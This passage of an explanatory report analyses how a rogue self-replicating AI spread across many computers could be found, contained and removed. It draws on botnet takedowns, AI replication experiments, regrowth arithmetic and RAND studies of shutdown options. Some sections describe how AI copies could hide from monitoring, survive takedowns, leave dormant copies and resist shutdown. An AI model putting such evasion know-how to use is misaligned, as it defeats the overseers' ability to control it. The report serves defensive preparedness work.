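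A rushed removal tool could do serious harm. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, the company that later led the Sality operation, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world. During an AI outbreak, software makers would be under pressure to release a tool quickly, and a mistake could affect far more computers than the AI had reached. Software makers could release the tool to a small share of computers first, though this would cause some delay.

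### How well could an AI host hide?

All these methods except arrest depend on someone noticing the hosts or their traffic, and a large model makes that easier. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said that sending 100 GB through a company's network every time an AI hacked a new machine would be, for a skilled attacker, like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain", according to Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Experts interviewed by Live Science made the same point about monitored company networks.

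The argument is weaker for homes. A large video game can be as big as a 54 GB model, so an internet provider would have little reason to question the download. Sending 54 GB from a home is more unusual and would take hours. But few households monitor their own traffic, and a new host could download the model from a public site instead.

Inference also uses a lot of power. A graphics card that draws 300 watts all day uses 216 kilowatt-hours a month, probably enough to show on an electricity bill. The owner might notice the fan noise or a slow computer before that. A copy that ran for an hour a day would be much harder to notice, but it would do only a twenty-fourth of the work. The television boxes are the difficult case because they are cheap and people seldom check them, though an AI on them would work and spread slowly.

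An AI host should therefore usually be easier to detect than an Emotet or Sality bot, if somebody is looking. Sality survived for 23 years partly because its small program used so little of each computer's capacity. Cloud companies and large businesses are already looking, unlike most home users, so responders would probably find the powerful hosts first. That would help most in arrangement B, where the powerful hosts run the model for all the others.

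### The methods compared

| Method | What it depends on | A: model at a company | B: a few servers direct many machines | C: full copy on every host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkholing | Bots need orders from places that defenders can redirect | Isolates hijacked machines, but the AI keeps running | Idles the weak machines if it covers every server | Separates the copies, which carry on |
| False peer-list entries | Bots trust any machine that follows the protocol | Usually no peer list to change | Could lead weak machines away from the servers | Can only separate the copies |
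| The malware's update channel | The software obeys whoever has the server or keys | Could clean hijacked machines | Could stop the weak machines, probably not the servers | Probably fails |
| Exploiting a fault | Most machines share a fault that responders can reach | Possible on hijacked machines | Possible, but the program may change | Possible but untested, and copies may reinfect one another |
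| Seizing servers | A few machines matter, and the law can reach them | Unnecessary if the company cooperates | Very effective if no server is missed | Slow, because every host is a server |
| Arrest and asset seizure | The network needs a particular person or their money | Useful if a person directs or pays for the AI | Could end payments for rented servers | Leaves hijacked hosts running |
| Cloud and internet providers | The provider recognises the AI and is willing to act | Very effective, since the company can stop the model | Effective against servers in the cloud | Can stop cloud hosts and disconnect homes |
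| Operating-system and antivirus makers | Computers accept updates, and the tool recognises the AI | Can clean hijacked machines | Can clean machines that get updates | The best way to reach many home computers, but not old devices |

### Could anyone shut such a system down?

After Palisade's replication experiment, the group's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was quickly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", Landymore reports. He reasoned that the AI could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Air and colleagues write that a replicating AI would have "no single off switch", and Zhou and Freeman make much the same point about a replicating AI on household devices.

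Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR, raised this concern in 2023, before these experiments. They studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, and warned that it might become much harder to put bounds on an AI's capabilities once it could do all this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's work from 2024, goes further and argues that monitoring a model's use or shutting down servers would stop working once an AI could replicate reliably. That claim is too broad, because both methods would still work in arrangement A, and seizing servers could do a lot of damage to the AI in arrangement B.

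*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, argues that once copies were running in many organisations' systems, no single body would have the authority to order them all to stop. No one had that authority over Conficker either, but defenders still cut its author off from most of the bots by persuading registries one at a time.

Many security experts think these warnings are exaggerated. They objected more in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that swarms of AI agents might seize the whole internet within six to twelve months and hold it as "a persistent botnet". Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched", and Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, told Sabin that the internet is too varied for a single takeover. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne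 described the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei had cited, as negligence rather than a highly capable AI going rogue. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's experiment with television boxes.

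Other experts were less dismissive. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti pointed out that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, thought an AI that could spread without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, said the likelihood was unknown but "not zero".

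The two sides are often talking about different models. Thickstun called a takeover "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need huge data centres, but said he would worry more if there were evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence four months earlier, but it concerned open models small enough to run on one or a few chips. This evidence gives Ladish's warning some support for small models in weakly defended networks, while Thickstun's point about hardware still applies to the strongest models. The gap between the two positions will narrow if small models keep improving.

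They also mean different things by shutting an AI down. If it means stopping every copy with a single action, nobody could do that in arrangement C or to Sality. But defenders didn't need to remove every Sality bot to make the botnet useless to its operator. With a rogue AI, they might have to keep finding copies until too few were left to do serious harm.

How few hijacked computers could safely be left running depends on how capable the AI is. Some writers on AI safety forums worry most that a very capable AI could hide on a handful of computers while governments switched off everything they knew about, and then find a way back. Others reply that a strong model is far too big to hide like a virus, and that the more work it does, the easier it is to find.

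For today's models, the reply is mostly convincing. A few hidden copies of a 27-billion-parameter model would probably be little more than a nuisance. A trillion-parameter model would be more dangerous, but it would need about thirteen 80 GB chips, which together cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a month to rent. A single copy could plausibly run unnoticed in a data centre with thousands of such chips, and the forum writers are right that finding it could be very difficult. However, it would have to find money or stay hidden from the servers' owner, and it would need more hardware to grow.

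## How complete and how fast would removal have to be?

A takedown could miss some of a rogue AI's copies, which could then spread to new hosts. Whether the network recovered would depend on how many copies survived, how fast they multiplied and how fast responders could remove them. There seems to be no public case of anyone removing a self-replicating AI from the internet, so the best evidence on removal comes from ordinary malware.

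### Conficker, six years on

Owners took years to remove Conficker. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured the clean-up in 62 countries, using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker's author had lost control of most of the botnet early on and then abandoned it, so the figures mostly reflect what owners and internet providers did.

The researchers calculated the average number of IP addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour. A weekly count would have overstated the number of infections in countries such as Germany, where household addresses typically changed every 24 hours.

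In most countries, infections grew until around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The median decline was 37 percent a year, with a range from about 23 percent to over 50 percent. At 37 percent a year, half the infections are gone after about 18 months, but removing 99 percent takes almost ten years. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended. Owners were cleaning machines somewhat faster than these rates, because the worm was still spreading and some cleaned machines caught it again.

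Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that clean-up was faster in these countries. German and Dutch participants said they had passed the Conficker data to providers, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. That would have been a mistake, because a computer with Conficker was also open to other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole, or 6 percent when the researchers compared the two lists day by day.

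Many of the remaining owners were hard to reach. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected, so its victims were apparently slower than most people to replace their computers. Two North American providers said some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after a clean-up.

The study offers more evidence about what kept infections low in the first place. Infections per vulnerable Windows user peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries where unlicensed software was common as in similar countries where it was rare. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would otherwise have fixed the vulnerability and removed some infections. Finland, which had run a warning and clean-up system since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. This is encouraging, but Finland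 is only one country, and its low rates may have other causes.

Providers would probably give a rogue AI more attention than they gave an abandoned worm, but a response that relied on warning owners would still have to be many times faster than the Conficker clean-up to remove most copies within a year.

### A botnet that survived its own kill switch

Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent it an update that stopped the malware and replaced it with a program that made no network connections. About two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, although many people had considered the botnet finished. That was only about a quarter fewer than the roughly 17,000 an earlier study counted in 2022.

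Nobody appears to be running Mozi now. Each infected device holds a copy of the malware and passes it on through old weaknesses that many devices still have. It isn't clear how far the number of infected devices fell just after the kill switch, so today's infections may be survivors, new ones or both. Mozi is still the closest precedent for a rogue AI in arrangement C, because it has lasted two years without an operator. The kill switch removed the malware from many devices but did not prevent later infections of those devices or others like them.

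### Operation Endgame's repeated rounds

If one takedown isn't enough, police can carry out another. Operation Endgame has done this repeatedly since May 2024, when it targeted IcedID, SmokeLoader and other loaders. Its rounds have mostly taken down servers and cleaned hacked websites, so they are better evidence of how quickly criminals rebuild a service than of how quickly infections spread.

The May 2025 round hit DanaBot, a malware service dating from 2018, according to Zscaler's *Operation Endgame 2.0* (2025). ZeroFox counted 300 servers and 650 domains lost by DanaBot. Six months later, DanaBot returned with a new version and new command servers, as Paganini (2025) reported in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*. In November 2025, police disrupted more than 1,000 servers belonging to the password stealer Rhadamanthys and two other services,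 according to Hive Security.

In June 2026, police targeted SocGholish, the loader Amadey and another password stealer, StealC. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) puts the total at 326 servers and 142 domains. Police returned to StealC in November and took down another 102 of its servers, according to Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*. It is unclear whether the June operation had missed these servers or criminals had set them up since.

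StealC was hard to remove completely because it had no central control server. Each customer ran their own, according to ESET research in The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026). The subscription also included unlimited new builds of the malware, so a customer who lost a server could switch to another without paying for a new build.

The June operation had some effect. The security company SpyCloud, which contributes to Endgame, reported in *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t* that new StealC infections fell from an average of 389 a day to 162, while those of rival password stealers, including Rhadamanthys, held steady. But SpyCloud had less than two weeks of data after the takedown, and StealC infections had already fallen more than 90 percent before it, from a January peak averaging almost 9,500 a day. SpyCloud suggests that customers had left for newer products, partly because researchers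 had publicised security flaws in StealC's control panel.

Other services have recovered faster. A separate operation in May 2025 seized over 2,300 domains from the password stealer Lumma. Its operators said that police had wiped their central server but not seized it. By July, Lumma was almost as active as before, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*.

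A second round of takedowns can also achieve less than the first. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied two waves of police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The first wave cut visits to the seized sites by 80 to 90 percent, though replacement sites soon drew about 5,000 visits a day, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the original traffic. The second wave cut visits to the replacements by 70 percent, but traffic recovered within two weeks.

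### How much time a takedown buys

Emotet, Qakbot and the services that Endgame hit came back because people rebuilt them. A rogue AI in arrangement C could recover by copying itself, and a simple formula shows how long that would take.

Suppose responders remove a fraction *f* of the copies all at once, and the number of surviving copies then doubles every *D* days. The network is back to its old size after

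*D* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) days.

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes for the surviving copies to return to the original number. Removing 99 percent leaves one copy in a hundred, so recovery takes about 6.6 doublings, since six multiply the survivors by 64 and seven by 128.

| Share removed | Doublings needed | If copies double every 30 days | Every 3 days | Every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
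| 50% | 1 | 30 days | 3 days | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 3.3 | 100 days | 10 days | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 | 199 days | 20 days | 5 hours 32 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 | 299 days | 30 days | 8 hours 18 minutes |
| 99.99% | 13.3 | 399 days | 40 days | 11 hours 4 minutes |

The 30-day figure is only an illustration. A doubling time of three days fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that an AI on cheap household devices would take days to double.

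Each time responders cut the number of surviving copies to a tenth, regrowth takes another 3.3 doublings. That gives responders about 100 more days if copies double monthly, which is enough to prepare another operation, but less than three more hours if they double every 50 minutes.

The formula is unreliable when the number of survivors is close to zero, because a network with no copies left can't recover. If an AI has 150 copies and responders have a 99.9 percent chance of removing each one, there is an 86 percent chance that none survives. With 7,000 copies, they would expect to miss seven. To have a 90 percent chance of removing all 7,000, they would need about a 99.9985 percent chance of removing each one. These figures assume that each miss is independent, but one uncooperative hosting company could protect many copies.

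### Where the 50 minutes comes from

The Decoder reports that in Palisade's experiment, a model copied itself across a chain of servers, taking about 50 minutes per successful step. Palisade also built a public simulator that combines the measured times and success rates and lets every new copy make further copies. In the simulator, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Starting from one copy, that is 13.7 doublings, or about one every 53 minutes.

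Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak and easy to find as those in the experiment. Another 12 hours at the same speed would produce 169 million copies, almost certainly far more than the number of vulnerable servers that could run the model.

The simulated copies may also be better at replicating than real ones would be. The figure of 13,000 seems to be based on every copy replicating as well as Claude, but the Qwen model that Claude installed in the experiment succeeded in only 19 percent of its own attempts.

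Slow connections would add further delay. If each doubling took the six hours needed to send a 54 GB model between homes, the copies would need about 40 hours to recover from the removal of 99 percent of them. Downloading the weights from a public site could shorten this, and a future model that attacked several machines at once might even double its copies in less than 50 minutes. But the models and methods that Palisade tested could probably sustain only a much slower pace on the real internet.

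### When removal takes time

The formula assumes that responders remove all the copies at the same moment. If removal takes two weeks, the copies that responders haven't reached yet can keep spreading, and each doubling cancels out one halving.

Suppose responders work at a steady rate that would remove 99 percent of the copies in two weeks if the AI weren't spreading. That is equivalent to halving the number of copies 6.6 times. If spreading doubles the number every 30 days, there is about half a doubling in those two weeks, and about 1.4 percent of the original number is left. If it doubles the number every three days, there are 4.7 doublings, and 25 percent is left. If it doubled the number every 50 minutes, there would be time for about 400 doublings, so the AI would run out of hosts long before the two weeks were over, and the clean-up would hardly slow it down.

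Removal can also continue indefinitely, as it does when owners clean their computers one by one. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread between AI agents, applies a standard model from epidemiology in which a cleaned machine can be infected again. The number of infections then levels off when new infections balance removals. If copies double every *D* days when hosts are plentiful, and removal alone would halve their number every *H* days, the infected share of suitable hosts settles at 1 − *D*/*H*. If *H* is smaller than *D*, the infection dies out.

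Conficker's infections halved about every 540 days. If an AI doubled every 30 days and owners removed it at Conficker's rate, it would settle on about 94 percent of the suitable hosts. Halving the copies every 60 days would still leave it on 50 percent. To eliminate it, responders would have to keep halving the copies in less than 30 days.

### How many hosts there are to infect

No infection can double forever. Asghari and colleagues modelled Conficker's growth with a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off near a ceiling, in this case the number of vulnerable computers. Conficker seems to have peaked because it ran out of new machines to infect, so its peak in each country is a rough measure of that ceiling. Peaks were higher in countries with more unlicensed software, which suggests that updates lower the ceiling.

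For a rogue AI in arrangement C, the number of computers that it can break into and that can run the model limits the number of copies. Suppose all 10,000 such computers are infected and responders remove 99 percent of the copies. Growth slows as free hosts become scarce, so the AI needs almost ten of its initial doubling times to get back to 9,000 copies, compared with about 6.5 if hosts were unlimited.

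If responders also close the way into 8,000 of those computers, the AI can never have more than 2,000 copies. It would probably also spread more slowly. If it picked targets at random from the original 10,000, only one in five would still be open to attack, so finding the next host could take up to five times as long. If most of the doubling time went to finding hosts, it would rise from 30 days to almost 150, and removing 99 percent of the copies would set the AI back by up to 1,000 days instead of 199.

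Patching computers to keep out an AI is harder than patching them to keep out an ordinary worm. An ordinary worm exploits the same security hole in many machines, which Moore, Shannon and colleagues call "homogeneous security vulnerabilities" in *Internet Quarantine*. Guan and colleagues built an AI worm that devised a separate attack for each target, so an update that fixed one hole in 8,000 computers might still leave many of them open to other attacks.

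Responders could also lower the ceiling by limiting how many machines can run the model, mainly by getting cloud companies to check who uses their powerful chips. This would work best against a large model. Compressing a model to fit gaming graphics cards would raise the ceiling, perhaps by a lot.

### What responders should put first

If there were only a few dozen copies, responders should concentrate on finding every one, because the AI could not recover if they removed them all. If the AI was spreading slowly, they might be justified in delaying the operation for a few days to find the last copies. The same would apply in arrangement B, where the copies that matter are on the few servers running the model. Removing 99 percent of the weak machines would achieve little if those servers could take over new ones.

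If there were thousands of copies and they doubled about once a month, completeness would still matter most, but responders could miss some copies and still stop the network from growing. They would have to repeat an operation that removed 99 percent of the copies at least every 199 days, or one that removed 90 percent at least every 100 days. Endgame's rounds have been between five and twelve months apart, so police would have to work faster than they did for most of that campaign, and they would have to hit the same target each time.

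If the copies doubled every few days, acting everywhere at once would matter more. Responders would do better to prepare quietly and remove 95 percent of the copies in an afternoon than to remove 99 percent over two weeks. With a doubling time of three days, the first approach would leave 5 percent of the original number of copies and the second 25 percent.

If the number of copies doubled every 50 minutes, an operation organised after the outbreak began would almost certainly come too late. The one-day wait for a court order in the Coreflood case would allow up to 29 doublings, enough for a single copy to spread to every host it could reach. Closing the common ways in and limiting access to suitable chips before the outbreak would help most. Responders could still remove the copies afterwards, but they would have to secure each machine as they cleaned it, or they would face the same problem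 as with Mozi.

Nobody knows which of these situations is realistic, because there seem to be no public figures for how fast an AI would spread among real servers or how many vulnerable computers could run a useful model.

During an outbreak, responders might not know what share of the copies they had removed, since a copy in arrangement C may never contact a sinkhole. Suppose responders found 1,000 copies and removed them all, but another 200 had stayed hidden. They would think they had removed every copy when they had removed only 83 percent, and the network would be back to its old size after 2.6 doublings.

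## What could be done if a takedown were not enough?

If a rogue AI spread faster than responders could remove its copies, governments might consider measures that nobody has used against a botnet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three of them: software that hunts the AI, a shutdown of the global internet, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. He picked options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumes an AI far more dangerous than those in the Palisade and worm experiments, one that threatens the US government's survival and human welfare on a large scale. He doubts that any of these options would work reliably against it.

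### Sending software after the AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of hunting software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected computers and remove the rogue AI from them. Both would need to be good at hacking, but Vermeer thinks that if a rogue AI had this ability, defenders could probably build software that had it too.

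Keeping control of the hunter would be harder. Strict limits on what it may do could make it lose to an AI that has none, but a hunter with complete freedom might become a second rogue AI. Defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrape together computing power from hijacked machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits.

He considers a built-in off switch for the vermin desirable but not essential, since the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them. The only well-known precedent suggests that leaving the switch out would be a mistake.

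#### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a hole in Windows that Microsoft had fixed but many owners had not yet patched. A week later another worm, Welchia, spread through the same hole. It deleted Blaster and tried to close the hole by downloading Microsoft's fix and restarting the computer to apply it, according to Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*.

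Welchia also did a lot of damage. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when many computers in a company downloaded the fix at once, the traffic could bring down its network. Welchia itself then had to be cleaned up. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that only 20 to 30 percent of the computers infected with Welchia had been cleaned. The worm apparently removed itself from the rest when they restarted after 1 January 2004. This estimate was rough, but it suggests that the expiry date removed Welchia from more computers than the clean-up did. Blaster outlasted Welchia and was still trying to infect new computers a year later.

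Welchia shows that a program can spread by itself and secure computers whose owners have ignored a security update, but also that the traffic alone can do serious harm. A hunter that carried a 54 GB model to every computer would create far more traffic than Welchia did, so defenders would probably keep the model in their own data centres and send out only a small program.

The precedent is much weaker evidence about whether a hunter could beat an AI. Blaster was a fixed program with a known file name, and it did nothing to resist removal. A rogue AI might change its own program or close the security holes the hunter needed to get in. A government that released a hunter would also change computers around the world without their owners' consent, which raises the same legal problem as the FBI's Qakbot file on a larger scale.

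Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, but calls them highly speculative. There appears to be no public test of such a tool against a self-replicating AI.

### Shutting down the internet

A global shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it.

| Target | What responders would do | Main obstacles |
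|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Get the largest network operators to withdraw the routes that direct traffic to them | Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change |
| Domain name system | Shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's directory | Other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use numeric addresses |
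| Physical connections | Disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables | There are over 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables, as well as private and satellite links |

The domain name system may be the easiest target politically. Twelve organisations run the root servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all shut these servers down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need domain names more than an AI does, so this might hurt the responders more than the AI.

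Cutting physical connections would be harder for a rogue AI to get around. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting the internet completely would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it infeasible.

Even a partial shutdown would slow the spread of a large model. A 54 GB file would take five days to send at 1 megabit per second. Existing copies could still exchange short messages easily, so the shutdown would do much less to stop them from coordinating.

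An internet shutdown would severely harm everyone else, because payments, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of power and water companies all depend on the internet to some extent. Vermeer also stresses that a shutdown would only contain the AI. In arrangement C, the copies would keep running. Responders would have to organise the removal without the internet, and software makers could not easily send out a removal tool.

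### Electromagnetic pulses and power cuts

One option would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to try to destroy the computers running the AI, or the power and communications equipment they need. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it.

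Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field to a tenth, and the construction of large data centres may protect them well. Long cables pick up more of the pulse, so the power grid might be damaged more than the chips running the AI.

A single explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere must recover after each one.

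The attack could cripple electricity, communications and computing for millions of people. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, it might recover sooner than the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer thinks a pulse could make sense only if the AI threatened humanity's existence and several other unlikely conditions held, and he concludes that it may not be a viable option.

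If responders know where the AI is running, he suggests cutting the power to that data centre or region instead. That might also be slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently do this quickly and lawfully. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. On-site backup power could also keep the AI running, as it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

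A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on known hardware. It would be much less useful against copies on thousands of home computers, because responders would have to find the homes or black out whole areas.

### Containing the AI before removing it

Vermeer suggests that governments could combine his options, using AI tools first, then limiting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes restricting the AI first and removing it afterwards. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two works are not entirely independent.

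In Gruetzemacher's framework, containment means cutting an AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. Neutralisation means making sure the AI can't return. He divides containment into three classes by how much infrastructure the authorities would have to restrict.

| Class | Restrictions | Examples against an AI that resists | Likely cost of the measures |
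|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Limited |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down cloud regions, dividing or disconnecting networks | Severe economic harm |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production | Catastrophic, possibly affecting billions of people |

Botnet takedowns would roughly fit Class 0, since they left shared infrastructure running. Gruetzemacher argues that the authorities should move up a class only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. This rule is sensible, but in the first days of an outbreak officials might have little idea how much damage the AI would go on to do. His framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, even though he says Class 2 measures would require extremely high confidence.

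He also proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. Like those that halt trading when share prices fall sharply, these can be reset quickly once someone has fixed the cause. If an AI were deliberately resisting control, he would keep each restriction in place until responders had verified that the threat was gone.

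#### Why reconnecting too early would bring it back

Containment can stop an AI from spreading without removing any of its copies. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, their number would double every three days if none were removed, and responders work at a rate that would remove 99 percent of them in two weeks if they were not spreading. If the network keeps running, about 2,500 copies remain after two weeks. If shutting down the network stops the spread completely and responders can still work at the same rate, 100 remain.

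If the network then comes back, those 100 copies could grow to 10,000 again in about 20 days. If responders had removed no copies during the shutdown, they would face all 10,000 immediately, after two weeks of severe disruption. The shutdown is worthwhile only if responders use it to find nearly all the copies or block the routes the AI uses to get into computers.

The cost of staying disconnected would rise every day, so officials would face pressure to reconnect. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies that restart once restrictions ease. He says replacing the network and computing equipment would make a return very unlikely, but expects governments to consider this only after a near-existential disaster.

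He would use Vermeer's hunting software mainly for neutralisation, because it can't cut an AI off from computers and power as quickly as a shutdown can. But the software would need a network to reach the infected computers, and containment might have disconnected them. Responders could reconnect one part of the network at a time and let the software search it before reconnecting the next.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that Class 1 measures would work only if the AI depended on infrastructure that the authorities could control. A large group of weaker copies on household devices might not depend on such infrastructure. His framework therefore fits an AI in a few data centres better than it fits the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested on television boxes.

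### A rehearsal of the worst case

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Fifty people, including 17 current or former US government officials, played senior officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread worldwide.

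The participants found it hard to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once. The participants did identify some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

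In a real crisis, investigators might find an AI agent on a hijacked computer and still not know after a week whether a criminal was directing it, as in the dental clinic case.

Many participants in the exercise thought the government's existing capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This partly reflects the scenario, in which the AI had already spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The exercise recorded people's judgements and did not test any of the responses. Still, participants identified some practical gaps, such as not knowing which vulnerable systems to disconnect first or whether they could shut down only the dangerous ones. In one run, they also worried that the AI would have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response.

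### Cheaper preparations

Governments and companies could prepare now without building hunting software or planning nuclear explosions. Most of the proposals are meant to let responders act sooner, while an AI might still be on only a few computers.

#### Agreements with companies and other countries

Participants in the RAND exercise wanted ways to work quickly with the companies that make and operate connected machines. They also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before a crisis. Vermeer likewise argues that planning with partners in advance would give the United States more options than it has acting alone.

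Agreeing on a contact list and procedure in advance could have saved ICANN time during the Conficker response, when it suddenly had to reach more than a hundred national registries.

Some exercise participants worried that security and civil rights could suffer if the government required shutdown switches in many products. Responders might be able to use a switch to stop a dangerous robot, but someone else who gained control of the switch could stop a harmless one. Many of the machines might also come from foreign companies, so an agreement with American manufacturers would not cover them.

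#### Emergency legal powers

*US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports on the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both main American parties proposed in July 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Further proposals for emergency powers followed in California and Congress in November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, none was law by 23 November.

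These powers could help if the model ran at a company, but shutting it down there wouldn't stop copies on other people's computers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still unclear who could order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues add that the proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it.

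The British government rejected a similar idea in September 2026, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good reason not to rely on a national kill switch alone, but a country where the model is running could still use one to stop part of the problem.

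#### Rehearsals and clear thresholds

In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommend that AI companies agree in advance when to escalate an incident and hold regular training exercises. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Because companies are likely to notice a problem first, Gruetzemacher also wants them to write their own response plans.

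Rehearsals are relatively cheap, but talking through a shutdown can't show whether it works. Companies would also have to test the shutdown controls, ideally with little warning to the people who operate them. Even then, as Somani and colleagues point out, an AI may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Governments could also prepare for the effects of their own measures. Gruetzemacher recommends protecting supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power, partly because officials would be more willing to order a shutdown that people could survive. These preparations would cost far more than a rehearsal, but they would also help in other disasters.

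#### Records of powerful chips

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments keep track of high-end AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they propose recording where manufacturers and distributors send chips, and inspecting data centres. They also propose that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an AI to rent computers or earn money.

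Barnett and colleagues say manufacturers could start tracking shipments with existing technology, but chips that securely report their own location need much more work. They acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that waiting until a dangerous AI exists would require more intrusive measures. That argument is more persuasive for large data centres than for homes. The records would miss many of the computers that could run a compressed 27-billion-parameter model unless they included gaming graphics cards, which would mean monitoring millions of ordinary people.
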